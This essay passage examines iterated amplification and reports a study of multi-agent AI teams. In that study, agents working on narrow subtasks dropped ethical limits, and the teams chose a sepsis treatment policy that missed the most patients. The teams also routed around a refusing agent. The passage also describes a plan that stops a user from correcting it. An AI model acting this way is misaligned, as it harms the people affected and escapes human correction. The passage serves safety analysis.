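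Christiano's reply shifts much of the responsibility for safety to the splitter, as one of his own examples illustrates. Suppose H asks one worker "What does the user want?" and another "What would be best according to those wants?" Both questions sound innocent, but the answer to the first is only an approximation, and the answer to the second may be a plan that pursues that approximation too single-mindedly. Such a plan might even prevent the user from interfering, because a correction would get in its way.

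Christiano would ask what to do given that the description of what the user wants is only a best guess, which leaves a reason to consult the user. He admitted that being sensible isn't enough to choose the right wording, and that H would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. A worker who saw only the second question would have no particular reason to object to it.

Recent experiments with teams of AI agents support the claim that good behaviour isn't automatically preserved. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents that used the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for situations where US regulators had penalised real companies. The other two tasks involved writing software. On average, the teams did better on business goals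 but worse on ethics. The researchers based the ethics scores for the proposals on the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

With Claude Opus 4.1, proposals from single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. A language model gave these scores, but people who rated 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them also rated the single agents' proposals higher on ethics.

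The software tasks were closer to amplification, because a manager agent split the work and assigned the parts to other agents. In one task, the software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The teams of agents produced the cheapest treatment policies, which also missed the most cases. Shen and colleagues concluded from the records that agents working on a narrow part tended to drop ethical limits that applied to the whole.

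These tasks deliberately set business goals against ethics, and Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, not that every model or team would behave this way. Their teams also handled refusals differently from amplification. If one agent in the consulting team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. In amplification, a refusal would go back to H, who would know the original question and could stop. But H would have to treat the refusal as a warning and not just send the piece to another worker. When Shen and colleagues added simple review steps to their teams, the gap remained.
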